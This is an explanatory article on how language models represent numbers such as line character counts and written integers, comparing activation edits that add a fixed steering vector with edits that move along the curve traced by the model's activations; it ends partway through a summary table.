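# Changing a Number Inside a Language Model: Adding a Fixed Direction Versus Moving Along the Representation Curve

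## What does it mean to edit a number inside a language model?

Language models represent numbers as they process text, such as the current position in a line, counted in characters, or the age of a person in a word problem. The model encodes such a number in a long vector of internal values, called an activation, rather than in a separate memory slot. To edit the number, researchers change the activation during the computation, then check whether the model behaves as though the number were different. The two main methods are to add the same vector whatever the starting number, and to move the activation along the curve that the model's own activations trace as the number increases.

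Suppose a language model is continuing a text whose lines are at most 65 characters long. It is 42 characters into the current line, and the next word is "aluminum". The word and the space before it take nine characters, which would bring the line to 51, so the model should write the word. An experimenter then alters an activation to make the model behave as if it were 60 characters in. The text is unchanged, but adding nine characters to 60 gives 69, which is over the limit, so the model should predict a line break instead. If it does, the experimenter has probably found the model's character count and changed it.

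Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, made edits of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Their prompt also stood at 42 characters with "aluminum" to come, and they tried a whole range of other counts in place of 42. (Their lines broke at 50, so the unedited model had to break the line before the word.)

### What the experimenter changes

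A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by an integer. In the example given in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes 1777. The integer doesn't show that the word has three letters, so a model that breaks lines in the right place must have learned how long its tokens are and must add up those lengths as it goes.

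The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{(attention output)} + \text{(MLP output)}.$$

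This running sum is called the residual stream, and an activation here usually means its value at one token and one layer. That value has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer adds to the sum stays there until another layer removes it, so a change made early can reach every later layer. They also point out that the individual entries of the vector have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get the same behavior. The count therefore has to be a direction, or some larger shape, rather than a single entry. The same space also holds the current word, the grammar, the topic and any other information the model uses, and a good edit changes the count without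 changing any of these.

### Finding the number

The simplest way to isolate a count is to average activations. The centroid for 42 is the mean activation of all tokens, across many texts, that sit exactly 42 characters into their line. These tokens have little in common apart from the count, so most of the other information averages out, and the difference between the centroids for 42 and 60 is mostly a difference in count. Properties correlated with the count remain. For example, a token can be 120 characters into a line only if the lines are at least that wide, so the centroid for 120 also carries something about wide lines.

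Gurnee and colleagues computed 150 centroids, one for each count from 1 to 150. Researchers often compare vectors of this size using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the centroids vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Six directions captured 95% of the variance, so an experimenter can plot and edit the counts in those six dimensions and ignore the rest of the space.

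Keeping only the first few principal components is convenient, but PCA ranks directions by variance. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such a ranking depends on how one measures length in activation space. Directions with low variance can also matter. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suspects that what looks like noise beyond the first few components may be essential to how the model keeps neighboring values apart.

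A linear probe is a formula, $\hat n = w \cdot h + b$, fitted to individual activations instead of averages. The researcher fits the weights $w$ and constant $b$ on activations with known counts, then tests the probe on new ones. Alain and Bengio introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to see what information each layer makes available. The usual score for a numeric probe is $R^2$, which is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average.

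A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so it cannot show that the model uses what the probe found. Researchers test this with activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the matching activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. If it does, the saved activation carried something about the landmark that the rest of the model relies on. A patch can only detect what differs between the two prompts, so two English sentences about landmarks cannot show where the model stores the language of the text.

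Patching copies an activation from a real run. Editing a number is similar, but the experimenter usually constructs the new activation, for instance by subtracting the centroid for 42 and adding the centroid for 60. Heimersheim and Nanda say an advantage of patching between prompts is that it tends to keep the model closer to ordinary conditions than crude methods like setting activations to zero. A constructed activation might not keep the model close to those conditions, and much of the disagreement over how to edit numbers is about this problem.

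### A direction or a curve

The case for adding a vector comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). On this view, the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's behavior toward the concept. In the classic example from word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1976 cognitive science paper, where it meant that people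 encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line.

In the number-line picture, the activation for a count $n$ is $h = n\,v + r$, where $v$ is a fixed vector and $r$ is everything else. Adding $18v$ changes 42 to 60 or 10 to 28, so an experimenter can raise the count by 18 without knowing its starting value. Changing a model's output by editing its activations is called steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes most existing steering methods as additions of this sort, which their users commonly justify by the linear representation hypothesis.

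Olah, who helped popularize the linear representation hypothesis, later wrote that its original statement had mixed up two claims. The first is that each feature is a single direction. The second is that features add together and scale, so that a longer vector means more of the same thing. A count could satisfy the second claim without the first. Each value would then have its own direction, so lengthening the vector for 42 would represent 42 more strongly, and changing it to 60 would require rotating the vector. Gurnee and colleagues interpret their counts in roughly this way, with length representing the model's confidence in its estimate.

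On the rival view, joining the centroids in order gives a curve that bends through several dimensions. A single number, the intrinsic coordinate, still specifies where an activation lies on the curve, much as a milepost number specifies a place on a mountain road. Mile 42 and mile 60 are 18 miles apart by road, but the compass bearing from one to the other is generally different from the bearing from mile 10 to mile 28, and anyone who follows the bearing leaves the road. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, therefore fit a smooth curve through the centroids, change the coordinate, and use the activation at the new point on the curve.

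Gurnee and colleagues argue that a model represents counts along a curve because a curve can keep neighboring counts distinguishable while keeping all the vectors at similar lengths. To tell 41 from 42 despite noise, the model needs some minimum gap between neighboring counts. With 150 such gaps along a straight line, the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1, and transformers handle such large differences in length badly.

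Adding a fixed vector works when the concept lies on a straight line, according to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language companion to the work of Wurgaft and colleagues. Whether a given number lies on a straight line in a given model has to be measured.

### Reading, layout and editing

Researchers describe a number as "linearly represented" on the strength of quite different findings, and it helps to keep three questions apart:

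- Reading: can a linear probe recover the value from the activation?
- Layout: do the centroids lie along a straight line?
- Editing: does adding one fixed vector change the value correctly, wherever it starts?

A successful probe shows that a value can be read from the activation, but it leaves the other two questions open. Suppose the activation for a value $t$ is the point $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$, so that the points form a spiral staircase around a central shaft as $t$ increases. A probe that uses only the height recovers $t$ exactly, with an $R^2$ of 1, even though the points don't lie on a straight line. If we add $(0, 0, \pi)$ to raise the value by $\pi$, or half a turn, the probe's output rises by $\pi$ as intended, but the new point is off the staircase because the stairs at that height are on the opposite side of the shaft.

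Whether the edit works depends on what the later layers respond to, and the probe's score is the same either way. If they respond only to height, adding one fixed vector works perfectly even though the layout is curved, but if they respond to the angle instead, the edit changes nothing they use.

The real count resembles the staircase at least in how well a linear probe can read it. A probe in Claude 3.5 Haiku reached an $R^2$ of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model represents the count along a single line. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) make the point more generally in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Given enough features, even random ones, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, a probe did about as well on a wide network with random weights as on a trained one, even though the values lay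 on a saddle-shaped surface in the random network and on a flat one in the trained network, which was suitably regularized. Their other experiments are on vision models, but the mathematical argument does not depend on the type of network.

Another problem is that reading and editing call for different kinds of object, as Yao and colleagues show by changing coordinates. If we rescale one entry of the activation so that its values double, a vector meant for adding must have that entry doubled too, whereas a probe must have its weight there halved to give the same reading. Because both are lists of numbers of the same length, researchers can add a probe's weights to the activation as an edit, and sometimes do. This assumes a particular way of measuring distance in the space, and that assumption needs its own support.

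Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between forming a representation and using it. A count can be readable in an activation that the rest of the model does not use. They also discuss the best-known attempt to unify the different senses of "linear", by Park and colleagues in 2024, and observe that its theory covers only the model's last layer. Gurnee and colleagues made their line-count edits in early layers, which the theory does not cover.

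Even if the centroids lay on a straight line, adding a fixed vector might not change the count by the same amount everywhere. If the centroids crowded together at high counts, a vector that adds 18 at low counts would add more than 18 at high counts.

Researchers borrow the term "dose-response" from pharmacology to describe an edit's effect more finely than yes or no. The dose is the size of the edit, and the dose-response is how the output changes as the dose grows. For a trait like cheerfulness, it may be enough that more of the vector gives more of the trait, up to a point. Braun notes that the effect can saturate, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that steering effects were about linear at small doses and tapered off at larger ones. Numbers allow a much stricter test, because a dose meant to add 18 should add 18, and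 twice that dose should add 36.

One common explanation for a bad dose-response is that the edit has gone off-manifold, into a region of activation space that ordinary inputs rarely or never produce. The point in mid-air beside the staircase is off-manifold. Training directly shaped the later layers' behavior only on activations that real text produces, so their response to other activations may not be sensible. An off-manifold edit can still work if the later layers respond only to height, because they will then treat the point in mid-air exactly like the one on the stairs.

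## What shape do counts and numbers take in a model's activations?

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the number whose shape researchers have mapped in most detail. To map it, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They ran the model on this text and averaged its early-layer activations into the 150 centroids described above. The centroids form something like a corkscrew in the first three of the six main directions and a more complicated twist in the other three.

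### The character-count curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found this curve in pieces, using a dictionary of 10 million "features" for the model. A feature is a direction with a strength that is zero on most tokens, and adding up the few active features approximately rebuilds the activation. Ten features responded smoothly to the count. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. When the researchers rebuilt the centroids from these ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features.

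The features cover wider ranges at higher counts, so the model tracks its position more precisely near the start of a line than near the end. Dictionaries of other sizes gave very similar ranges, which suggests that the ranges are not specific to one dictionary. The count is also partly tied to the line width. Of three features covering roughly the same stretch of the line, one was active at every width, one was more active on wide lines, and one was more active close to the end of the line, differences that a centroid averages over.

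The clearest sign of bending is in the cosine similarities between centroids. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The centroid for a given count is similar to those for nearby counts. Further away the similarity drops below zero, and further still it rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the ripples that appear beside a sharp peak in signal processing. Ringing could not happen if the centroids lay on a straight line. A point moving along a straight line only turns away from its starting direction, as seen from the origin, so its similarity to the starting point cannot rise again after falling.

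Ringing comes from fitting many counts into few dimensions. Suppose each count should be similar to its neighbors and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. If we join the ends of the range to make a circle, the similarity between two counts depends only on the gap $m$ between them, and we can write it as a sum of waves:

$$s(m) = c_0 + c_1\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi m}{150}\right) + c_2\cos\!\left(\frac{4\pi m}{150}\right) + \dots$$

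The constant takes up one dimension and each wave takes up two, so five dimensions can hold the constant and two waves. A sum of so few terms cannot make a narrow peak without ripples on either side. Waves of this kind describe the real centroids well, explaining at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most possible. Over the model's first few layers, the similarity peaks become narrower and the ripples grow, which means the count becomes more precise as the curve becomes more bent.

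### How a linear probe can read a bent curve

A linear probe can reach an $R^2$ as high as the 0.985 found for Claude even on a curve with no coordinate like the spiral staircase's height, which tracks the value exactly. Suppose the counts from 1 to 150 are spaced equally around a half circle, from one end of the diameter to the other. The curve bends so much that the step from 1 to 2 points the opposite way to the step from 149 to 150. The best linear probe uses only the position along the diameter, not the height above it. Its $R^2$ is also 0.985, though the exact match with Claude is a coincidence.

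The probe does well because position along the diameter changes almost evenly through the middle of the range, where the probe's error stays within about six characters. At the ends its error is larger, and it predicts about 15 for a count of 1. $R^2$ hides these larger errors because it pools all the counts into one score. Claude's curve bends through more dimensions than a half circle does, but those extra dimensions also give the probe more coordinates to combine.

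For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, an $R^2$ of 0.985 still means a typical error of about five characters, or one short word. Gurnee and colleagues got the same typical error from a different kind of probe, which chooses among the 150 possible counts. They take this as a sign that the model's count is itself somewhat noisy.

### Why one dimension is not enough

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a model would not keep this count on a straight line. The first is that, as described above, a line with 150 distinguishable steps needs very long vectors. The second is that the model normalizes activations, rescaling them to a standard length before each attention or MLP part uses them, so mostly their direction matters. Seen from the origin, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees, however long it is, and points far out along it have almost the same direction, so making the line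 longer helps very little.

The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by passing them through a learned matrix and multiplying the results together. If the count $n$ and the width $k$ were each a single number along one direction, the score would be some constant times $nk$. It would rise with either number, and nothing special would happen when the two were close. With two dimensions, the matrix can rotate one vector relative to the other. Suppose the model represents the count as $(\cos\omega n, \sin\omega n)$ and the width as $(\cos\omega k, \sin\omega k)$. If the head rotates the count forward by the equivalent of $\varepsilon$ characters, the score becomes

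$$\cos\big(\omega(n + \varepsilon - k)\big),$$

which peaks when the count is $\varepsilon$ characters short of the width.

Claude has attention heads that align its representations of counts and widths. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths have cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. One head's matrix brings the similarity close to 1, with each count best matching a slightly larger width. Several heads do this with different offsets, because one head alone gives about the same output for 5 characters remaining as for 17.

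Both reasons are after-the-fact explanations. Gurnee and colleagues did not test them by, for example, training a model with its count confined to a line. But another number in the same model fits the resolution argument. The number of characters remaining in the line covers a shorter range (they studied values below 40), and two directions capture 92% of the variance in its representation. Near the end of the model, the representation of values from 1 to 15 is only moderately curved. So even within one model and task, how much a representation bends seems to depend on the range of values and the layer.

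### Looking for the curve in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for similar curves in models that anyone can download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) searches seven such models. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and averaged the activations at each position in the line.

They recovered the general shape. In six of the seven models, three directions captured at least 93.9% of the variance between positions, and in the stronger models the positions lay in order along a smooth curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, the curve turned the same way at 99% of steps and made about one full turn over the line. They also found features that respond to only part of the line, including one in Llama that peaks near character 62.

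The signal was weaker than in Claude and appeared in later layers. The best $R^2$ for a linear probe was 0.868 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.852 in Qwen3 8B, 0.791 in Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.363 in GPT-2, and none of these models had its best layer among the first two. The twist in the fourth to sixth directions was also usually less regular.

The linear probe probably misses some of the information Qwen3 8B uses to place line breaks. An $R^2$ of 0.852 over 150 positions means a typical error of about 17 characters, and it is hard to see how the model could put 62.5% of its line breaks in the right place with such a rough count. Results from two Pythia models also suggest that the probe misses something. It did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m ($R^2$ of 0.744 against 0.724), but Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly and Pythia-160m only 36.1%.

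T-Tech wrapped every line in this reproduction at the same width, so the numbers of characters used and remaining always add up to about 150, and the results cannot show which of the two the curve represents. T-Tech also made no edits, so the work doesn't show that any of these models uses its curve.

### The helix for written numbers

A number written in the text, like the 42 in "42+25=", is a different case. The model sees the number directly, and often has to use its exact value. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the numbers lie roughly in order along the first principal component. The activations also repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so 42 resembles 52 and 62. To capture both patterns, they fitted this formula to the activation for a number $a$:

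$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \dots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each period $T$ has one cosine and one sine, which makes nine terms with the plain $a$, and the matrix $C$ places them in activation space. The plain $a$ is a straight number line. Each cosine and sine pair works like a dial. The $T=10$ dial turns once every ten numbers, so its angle gives the units digit. The $T=100$ dial turns once over the whole range, and the $T=2$ dial has only two positions, odd and even. Going from 42 to 52 does not move the dials for 2, 5 and 10. Going from 42 to 47 switches the $T=2$ dial from even to odd and moves the $T=10$ dial halfway round.

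To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted values into them. For example, they could run the model on "17+25=" and replace the activation at 17 with the formula's value for 42. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for 67, the answer to 42 + 25. The score is the logit, which the model later converts into a probability. They averaged over 100 pairs of prompts at each layer. For comparison, they also patched in the full activation from a real run, its first nine principal components, the dials without the straight line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in $a$. The table gives the rise in score for GPT-J at each method's best layer.

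| Task | Full activation | Helix | Dials only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Is $a$ odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

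For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the full activation, while the polynomial, which has as many terms, achieves 37%. A straight line is a special case of the polynomial, so it would presumably do no better. Removing the line from the helix reduces the effect only slightly, so most of the effect comes from the circular components. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result. The helix still beat the principal components when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, and it had no effect when they fitted it to the numbers in shuffled order.

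The helix does worse than the principal components at division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may use structure in these tasks that the helix doesn't capture. In the division task, the polynomial does exactly as well as the helix, perhaps because rounding down to a multiple of 5 depends mostly on the number's rough size. The helix formula also applies only to numbers below 100. GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

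Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the straight part is precise enough on its own for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 with an $R^2$ of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their points on the line and looking for the nearest answer. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. An $R^2$ of 0.997 over this range still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is small for judging which of two numbers is bigger but large enough to make most exact sums wrong.

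### Refinements to the helix

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared several possible shapes in the same three models. They gave the models addition and multiplication problems and scored how well each shape fit the activations on the "=" sign, with a penalty for unneeded flexibility. They did this for 108 quantities, such as the two numbers, their digits and the carries. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value, scored best in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons, and a torus, which combines two circles, scored best in 230. A straight line never scored best. An ordinary helix did so only twice, but it had a single period, so this isn't evidence against the four-period version.

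Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the models use these shapes. Removing the directions a shape occupied lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for removing everything the probe had picked out. Only about 42% of the shapes affected the output by more than the researchers' threshold. When they removed related quantities from the activation, they found that 81% of the shapes were inherited from those quantities. For example, the last digit of a product inherits its shape from quantities such as the product of the two last digits. Editing one quantity in a calculation may therefore change several.

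The periodic pattern is common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like number representations throughout the layers of its models, and very similar input vectors for numbers across different models. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the input vectors of every pretrained model examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. So the periods alone are weak evidence that a model has learned anything about digits.

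Fu and colleagues trained small models of several designs on the same text. In a transformer, a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from its input vector with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In an LSTM, an older design, the probe did no better than chance, even though the period of 10 was stronger than in the transformer. The LSTM's average vectors for the ten last digits were well separated, but individual numbers scattered so widely around those averages that the groups overlapped. Averaging removes scatter from centroid curves too, so a clean curve doesn't show how closely individual activations follow it.

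### Evidence for a straight number line

The main early evidence for a straight line comes from *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (January 2024). Zhu, Dai and Sui gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Linear probes recovered the numbers with a high $R^2$ at every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better.

These probes predicted $\log_2 a$ rather than $a$ because the numbers covered such a wide range. Equal steps along the straight line in this result therefore multiply the number by equal factors. If adding a vector turns 10 into 20, adding it again gives 40. A high $R^2$ also doesn't require precise predictions here. With equal numbers of problems for each length from 2 to 10 digits, predictions based only on the number of digits would give an $R^2$ of about 0.99. At every layer, fewer than half of the probes' predictions were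 within 1% of the true number.

These models split a long number into one token per digit, and a probe at each digit can read the value of the number so far. Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral on 5678 + 1234 and overwrote the activation at the 6 with one from a run where the first number was 9999. The answer became 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. Only the overwritten digit had changed, so the model apparently wasn't using the running value that the probe could read there.

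Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether the spacing is even or logarithmic by measuring the distances between centroids for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At every layer in the second half of both models, the distances matched the differences between the numbers' logarithms better than the differences between the numbers themselves. At the best layers in Llama, the logarithmic differences explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, while the plain differences explained 14–32%. The count features in Claude cover wider ranges as the count grows, which also suggests that larger values are closer together.

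The linear probes of Zhu and colleagues predicted the logarithms of numbers, so their results already agreed with Cacioli's finding of logarithmic spacing. Cacioli instead treats them as evidence for even spacing, and argues that linear probes can work because a logarithmic scale is close enough to straight over short stretches. Neither result rules out a curved representation. Points that are further apart in order are also further apart in distance on a gentle arc, as they are on a line, so Cacioli's comparison mainly tests spacing.

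The choice of numbers explains much of the remaining conflict with the helix. Above 10, every number that Cacioli tested except 15 was a multiple of 10. The $T=10$ dial is in the same position for all multiples of 10, so it could hardly show up in his distances. Kantamneni and Tegmark used every whole number from 0 to 99, and the dials were obvious. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports that models encode a number's size and whether it is odd or even as straight directions, which fits both pictures. The helix has a straight direction for size in its plain $a$ term and one for odd or even in its $T=2$ dial.

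An activation can therefore contain both a number line and a set of dials, and different tasks can depend on different parts. When Zhu and colleagues added their probe's direction to Mistral's activations, they counted any larger answer as a success, and up to 73% of cases succeeded. But an edit that turns 42 into exactly 60 for a sum would have to change the position on the number line and also set the dials to their positions for 60.

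## How do the two kinds of edit work, step by step?

Suppose an activation $h$ represents 42 and an experimenter wants it to represent 60. Researchers use four procedures, including the two already introduced, adding a fixed vector and following the curve. The other two, the centroid swap and the chord edit, share features with both. The centroid for 42 is written $\mu_{42}$, and $r = h - \mu_{42}$ is whatever else this activation contains, such as the current word and the topic.

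### Adding a fixed vector

The fixed-direction edit takes an activation, a vector $v$ and a dose $\alpha$, and produces

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The vector is the same for every starting value, so most of the work is in finding $v$ and choosing $\alpha$.

The simplest $v$ is the difference between two mean activations. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly match the bell curve, so its activations must carry an estimate of the curve's mean. The researchers averaged the last-layer activations for lists with a mean of 300, did the same for 700, and set $v = \mu_{700} - \mu_{300}$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ adds the whole step from 300 to 700. To get from 300 to 500, they used $\alpha = 0.5$, which assumes that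 half the vector produces half the change.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) still describes a construction of this type, contrastive activation addition, as the standard method for steering in general. It reports that between 1% and 5% of the vector's squared length lay along "sharp" directions, where a tiny change can make the model's behavior swing erratically. Removing that part barely changed the vector's direction or length, but it typically reduced the curvature of the model's response to steering about fourfold.

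A probe can also supply $v$. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe that classifies nine means from 300 to 700, with one weight vector for each. They subtracted the weights for 300 from those for 700 and rescaled the result to length 1. The dose $\alpha$ then has no natural unit. They say it is unclear which values of $\alpha$ are meaningful, and cite earlier work in which small doses did almost nothing and large ones broke the model's output.

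With a regression probe, $\hat n = w \cdot h + b$, the size of the edit is easy to choose. Adding $\alpha w$ to $h$ raises the probe's estimate by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$, so $\alpha = 18/\lVert w \rVert^2$ raises it by exactly 18. This guarantees a change only in the probe's estimate.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used a different kind of regression. They prompted Llama 2 13B for facts such as the birth years of 1,000 well-known people, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and recorded the year the model output, right or wrong. They then applied partial least squares, which finds directions along which the activations vary together with the answers, whereas PCA uses only the activations. Seven such directions predicted the birth year with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The edit adds a multiple of one of these directions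 to the activation.

Heinzerling and Inui say they had no principled way to choose the dose. They took 80 steps across the range that real activations cover along the direction. That is reasonable, but the edit adds the dose to the activation's existing value, so a large dose can push an activation well past the end of the range if it starts near that end.

### Swapping centroids

The centroid swap subtracts the centroid of the present value and adds the centroid of the wanted one:

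$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_{60} = \mu_{60} + r.$$

Gurnee and colleagues used this formula to change the character count in the "aluminum" prompt. They applied it in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, "also" and "called". To keep the two counts consistent, they set the one at "also" six characters lower than the one at "called". In one version they swapped the entire centroids. In another they changed only the part of the activation in the six main directions, which left out the small part of the difference between centroids that lies outside those directions.

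Like the fixed-direction edit, this edit adds a vector to the activation, but the result lands on the curve. If $r$ is zero, the new activation is exactly $\mu_{60}$, however much the curve bends between 42 and 60. The two centroids also set the size of the step, so there is no dose to choose.

To move along the curve, the experimenter has to know the number's current value, which isn't needed to add a fixed vector. A character count is easy to compute from the text, but a number the model computes itself is harder to know because the model may have computed it incorrectly.

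Even for a character count, the model's estimate is noisy. A token 42 characters into the line might have an activation closer to the centroid for 45. Then $r$ includes a step of about three characters in the curve's direction near 42. The swap adds the same step at 60, where the curve runs in a different direction, so the result is slightly off the curve. The error would be small on the half circle of counts in the earlier example, because the curve turns by only 22 degrees between 42 and 60.

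### Moving along the chord

The chord edit moves in a straight line between two centroids. Wurgaft and colleagues write it as

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1,$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the centroids of the starting and target values and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. They used 50 points along each line and recorded the model's output at every one.

The formula can be rearranged as $h_0 + t(h_1 - h_0)$, which is a fixed-direction edit with $v = h_1 - h_0$ and dose $t$, so several papers call it linear steering and use it to represent the simple method. But the experimenter picks a new vector for every pair of values, so the chord always reaches the target's centroid at $t = 1$ and can leave the curve only on the way there. A single vector used for all starting values can miss the target even at full dose. Experiments with chords therefore test a more favorable version of the straight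 edit than the one most people mean by "steering vector".

### Following the curve

For the along-the-curve edit, the experimenter first needs a function $s$ that turns an intrinsic coordinate $u$ into a point in activation space. The edit then interpolates between coordinates instead of activations:

$$\pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big), \qquad u_0 = s^{-1}(h_0),\quad u_1 = s^{-1}(h_1).$$

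Wurgaft and colleagues did this for ages in Llama 3.1 8B. To change an age from 30 to 50, the steps are:

1. Write many short problems of the form "Alice is 27 years old. Bob is 3 years older than Alice. How old is Bob?" They used 909, with answers from 10 to 100. Run the model on each and save the activation at the last token after layer 28. It has 4,096 entries.
2. Use PCA to reduce each activation to 64 coordinates.
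3. Average the reduced activations that share a correct answer. This gives 91 centroids, with about ten problems behind each.
4. Fit a smooth curve through the centroids in order of age.
5. Find the starting and target coordinates. Here the coordinate is just the position of the age in the sequence, so it amounts to $u_0 = 30$ and $u_1 = 50$.
6. Move the coordinate. Halfway, at $t = 0.5$, it is 40, and $s(40)$ is the new point.
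7. Convert the new point back to 4,096 entries and write it into the model, keeping the part of the original activation that the 64 coordinates don't cover.

The curve in step 4 is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials joined end to end. Numbering the centroids $i = 1, \dots, 91$, the piece between centroids $i$ and $i+1$ is

$$s(u) = a_i + b_i(u-i) + c_i(u-i)^2 + d_i(u-i)^3,$$

where each coefficient is a vector with 64 entries. There are 90 pieces and so 360 unknown vectors. Each piece must start and end at its own two centroids, which gives 180 conditions. The slopes and second derivatives of neighboring pieces must agree at the 89 centroids in the middle, which gives another 178. The last two conditions depend on the type of spline. For ages and letters, Wurgaft and colleagues used a natural spline, whose second derivative is zero at both ends. For weekdays and months they used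 a periodic spline, which closes into a loop, and took the coordinate from the angle around it.

This spline passes exactly through every centroid, so it also follows any noise in them. Some noise is likely, because each centroid is an average over ten problems. The same researchers also studied a continuous quantity, the position of a car in a simulated video. They divided the range of positions into 100 bins and fitted a smoothing spline, which can miss the bin averages slightly so that the curve is smoother.

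Because the spline interpolates the centroids exactly, $s(50)$ is the centroid for 50, and any other curve through the same centroids would give the same point. The fitted curve matters for values between centroids, such as 40.5, and for values with no labeled examples.

Step 5 is trivial because Wurgaft and colleagues always started from a centroid. An individual activation generally lies off the curve, where $s^{-1}$ is undefined. The usual remedy is to use the position of the nearest point on the curve, $u_0 = \arg\min_u \lVert Ph - s(u) \rVert$, where $P$ maps an activation to its 64 coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues describe reading the model's count this way. This method works less well where a curve bends back close to itself, because the nearest point may belong to a very different value.

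### Every edit adds some vector

Any edit amounts to adding a vector to the old activation, equal to the new activation minus the old one. The procedures differ in what this vector depends on. The table gives versions that keep $r$ unchanged when the value changes from $a$ to $b$, with $u_t = (1-t)u_0 + t u_1$.

| Edit | Vector added | Does it depend on the starting value? | Does it depend on the target? |
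|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | $\alpha v$ | No | Only through its length |
| Centroid swap | $\mu_b - \mu_a$ | Yes | Yes |
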